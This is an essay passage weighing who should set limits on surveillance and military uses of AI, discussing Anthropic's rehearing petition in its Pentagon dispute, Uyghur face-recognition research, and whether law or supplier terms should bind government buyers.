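On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

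Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the Department had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September. In June, a presidential memo had barred suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approved.

### Who should set the limits

Da Hora traces the harm of face recognition to the method itself, and so to the people who design it. She argues that greater accuracy cannot remove the harm, and she wants societies to refuse to base rights and access on numerical versions of a face. She objects to face recognition because it standardises people within a racial order that already treats some of them as deviant, not because it measures them. She is plainly right about accuracy in the case of the Uyghur alarm, since a more accurate one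 would be worse for Uyghurs. But if societies had refused to turn faces into numbers, the Chinese police would still have had identity cards, phone records and blood samples.

A more useful question is what a particular researcher could foresee. The engineers who built general face recognition could not have foreseen a Uyghur alarm, but Liu and his colleagues chose three minorities to photograph and named public security among the uses. They could reply that somebody else would have done the work, which is probably true given how many firms offered the product. Their refusal would therefore probably have saved few people from surveillance, but they are still responsible for the work they did.

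Employers can stop a project before publication if they know about it. Curtin investigated only after journalists had reported on the study, and Liu refused to answer some of the university's questions, resigned and took a post at Sun Yat-sen University in China. At Google, staff applied the pressure. Business Law Today treats such pressure as a difficulty for AI companies, whose staff may have joined to work on AI and not on defence projects. Staff have that influence only while they are hard to replace.

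The argument for leaving the decision to the buyer is strongest when the buyer is an elected government. Voters can remove a president but have no such control over Anthropic, and a company that can veto surveillance can also veto an operation that most of the public supports. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck lawfully, with the Supreme Court's approval. In Xinjiang, the buyer was itself doing the harm, and its victims could not vote it out.

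A law can bind every supplier and every agency, which a company's terms cannot. The European bans show that a law's effect depends heavily on its exceptions, and theirs are widest for national security, the area where the Pentagon dispute arose. Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law, so that they bound the Department whichever company it bought from. Officials who say they want neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons would have little reason to object.
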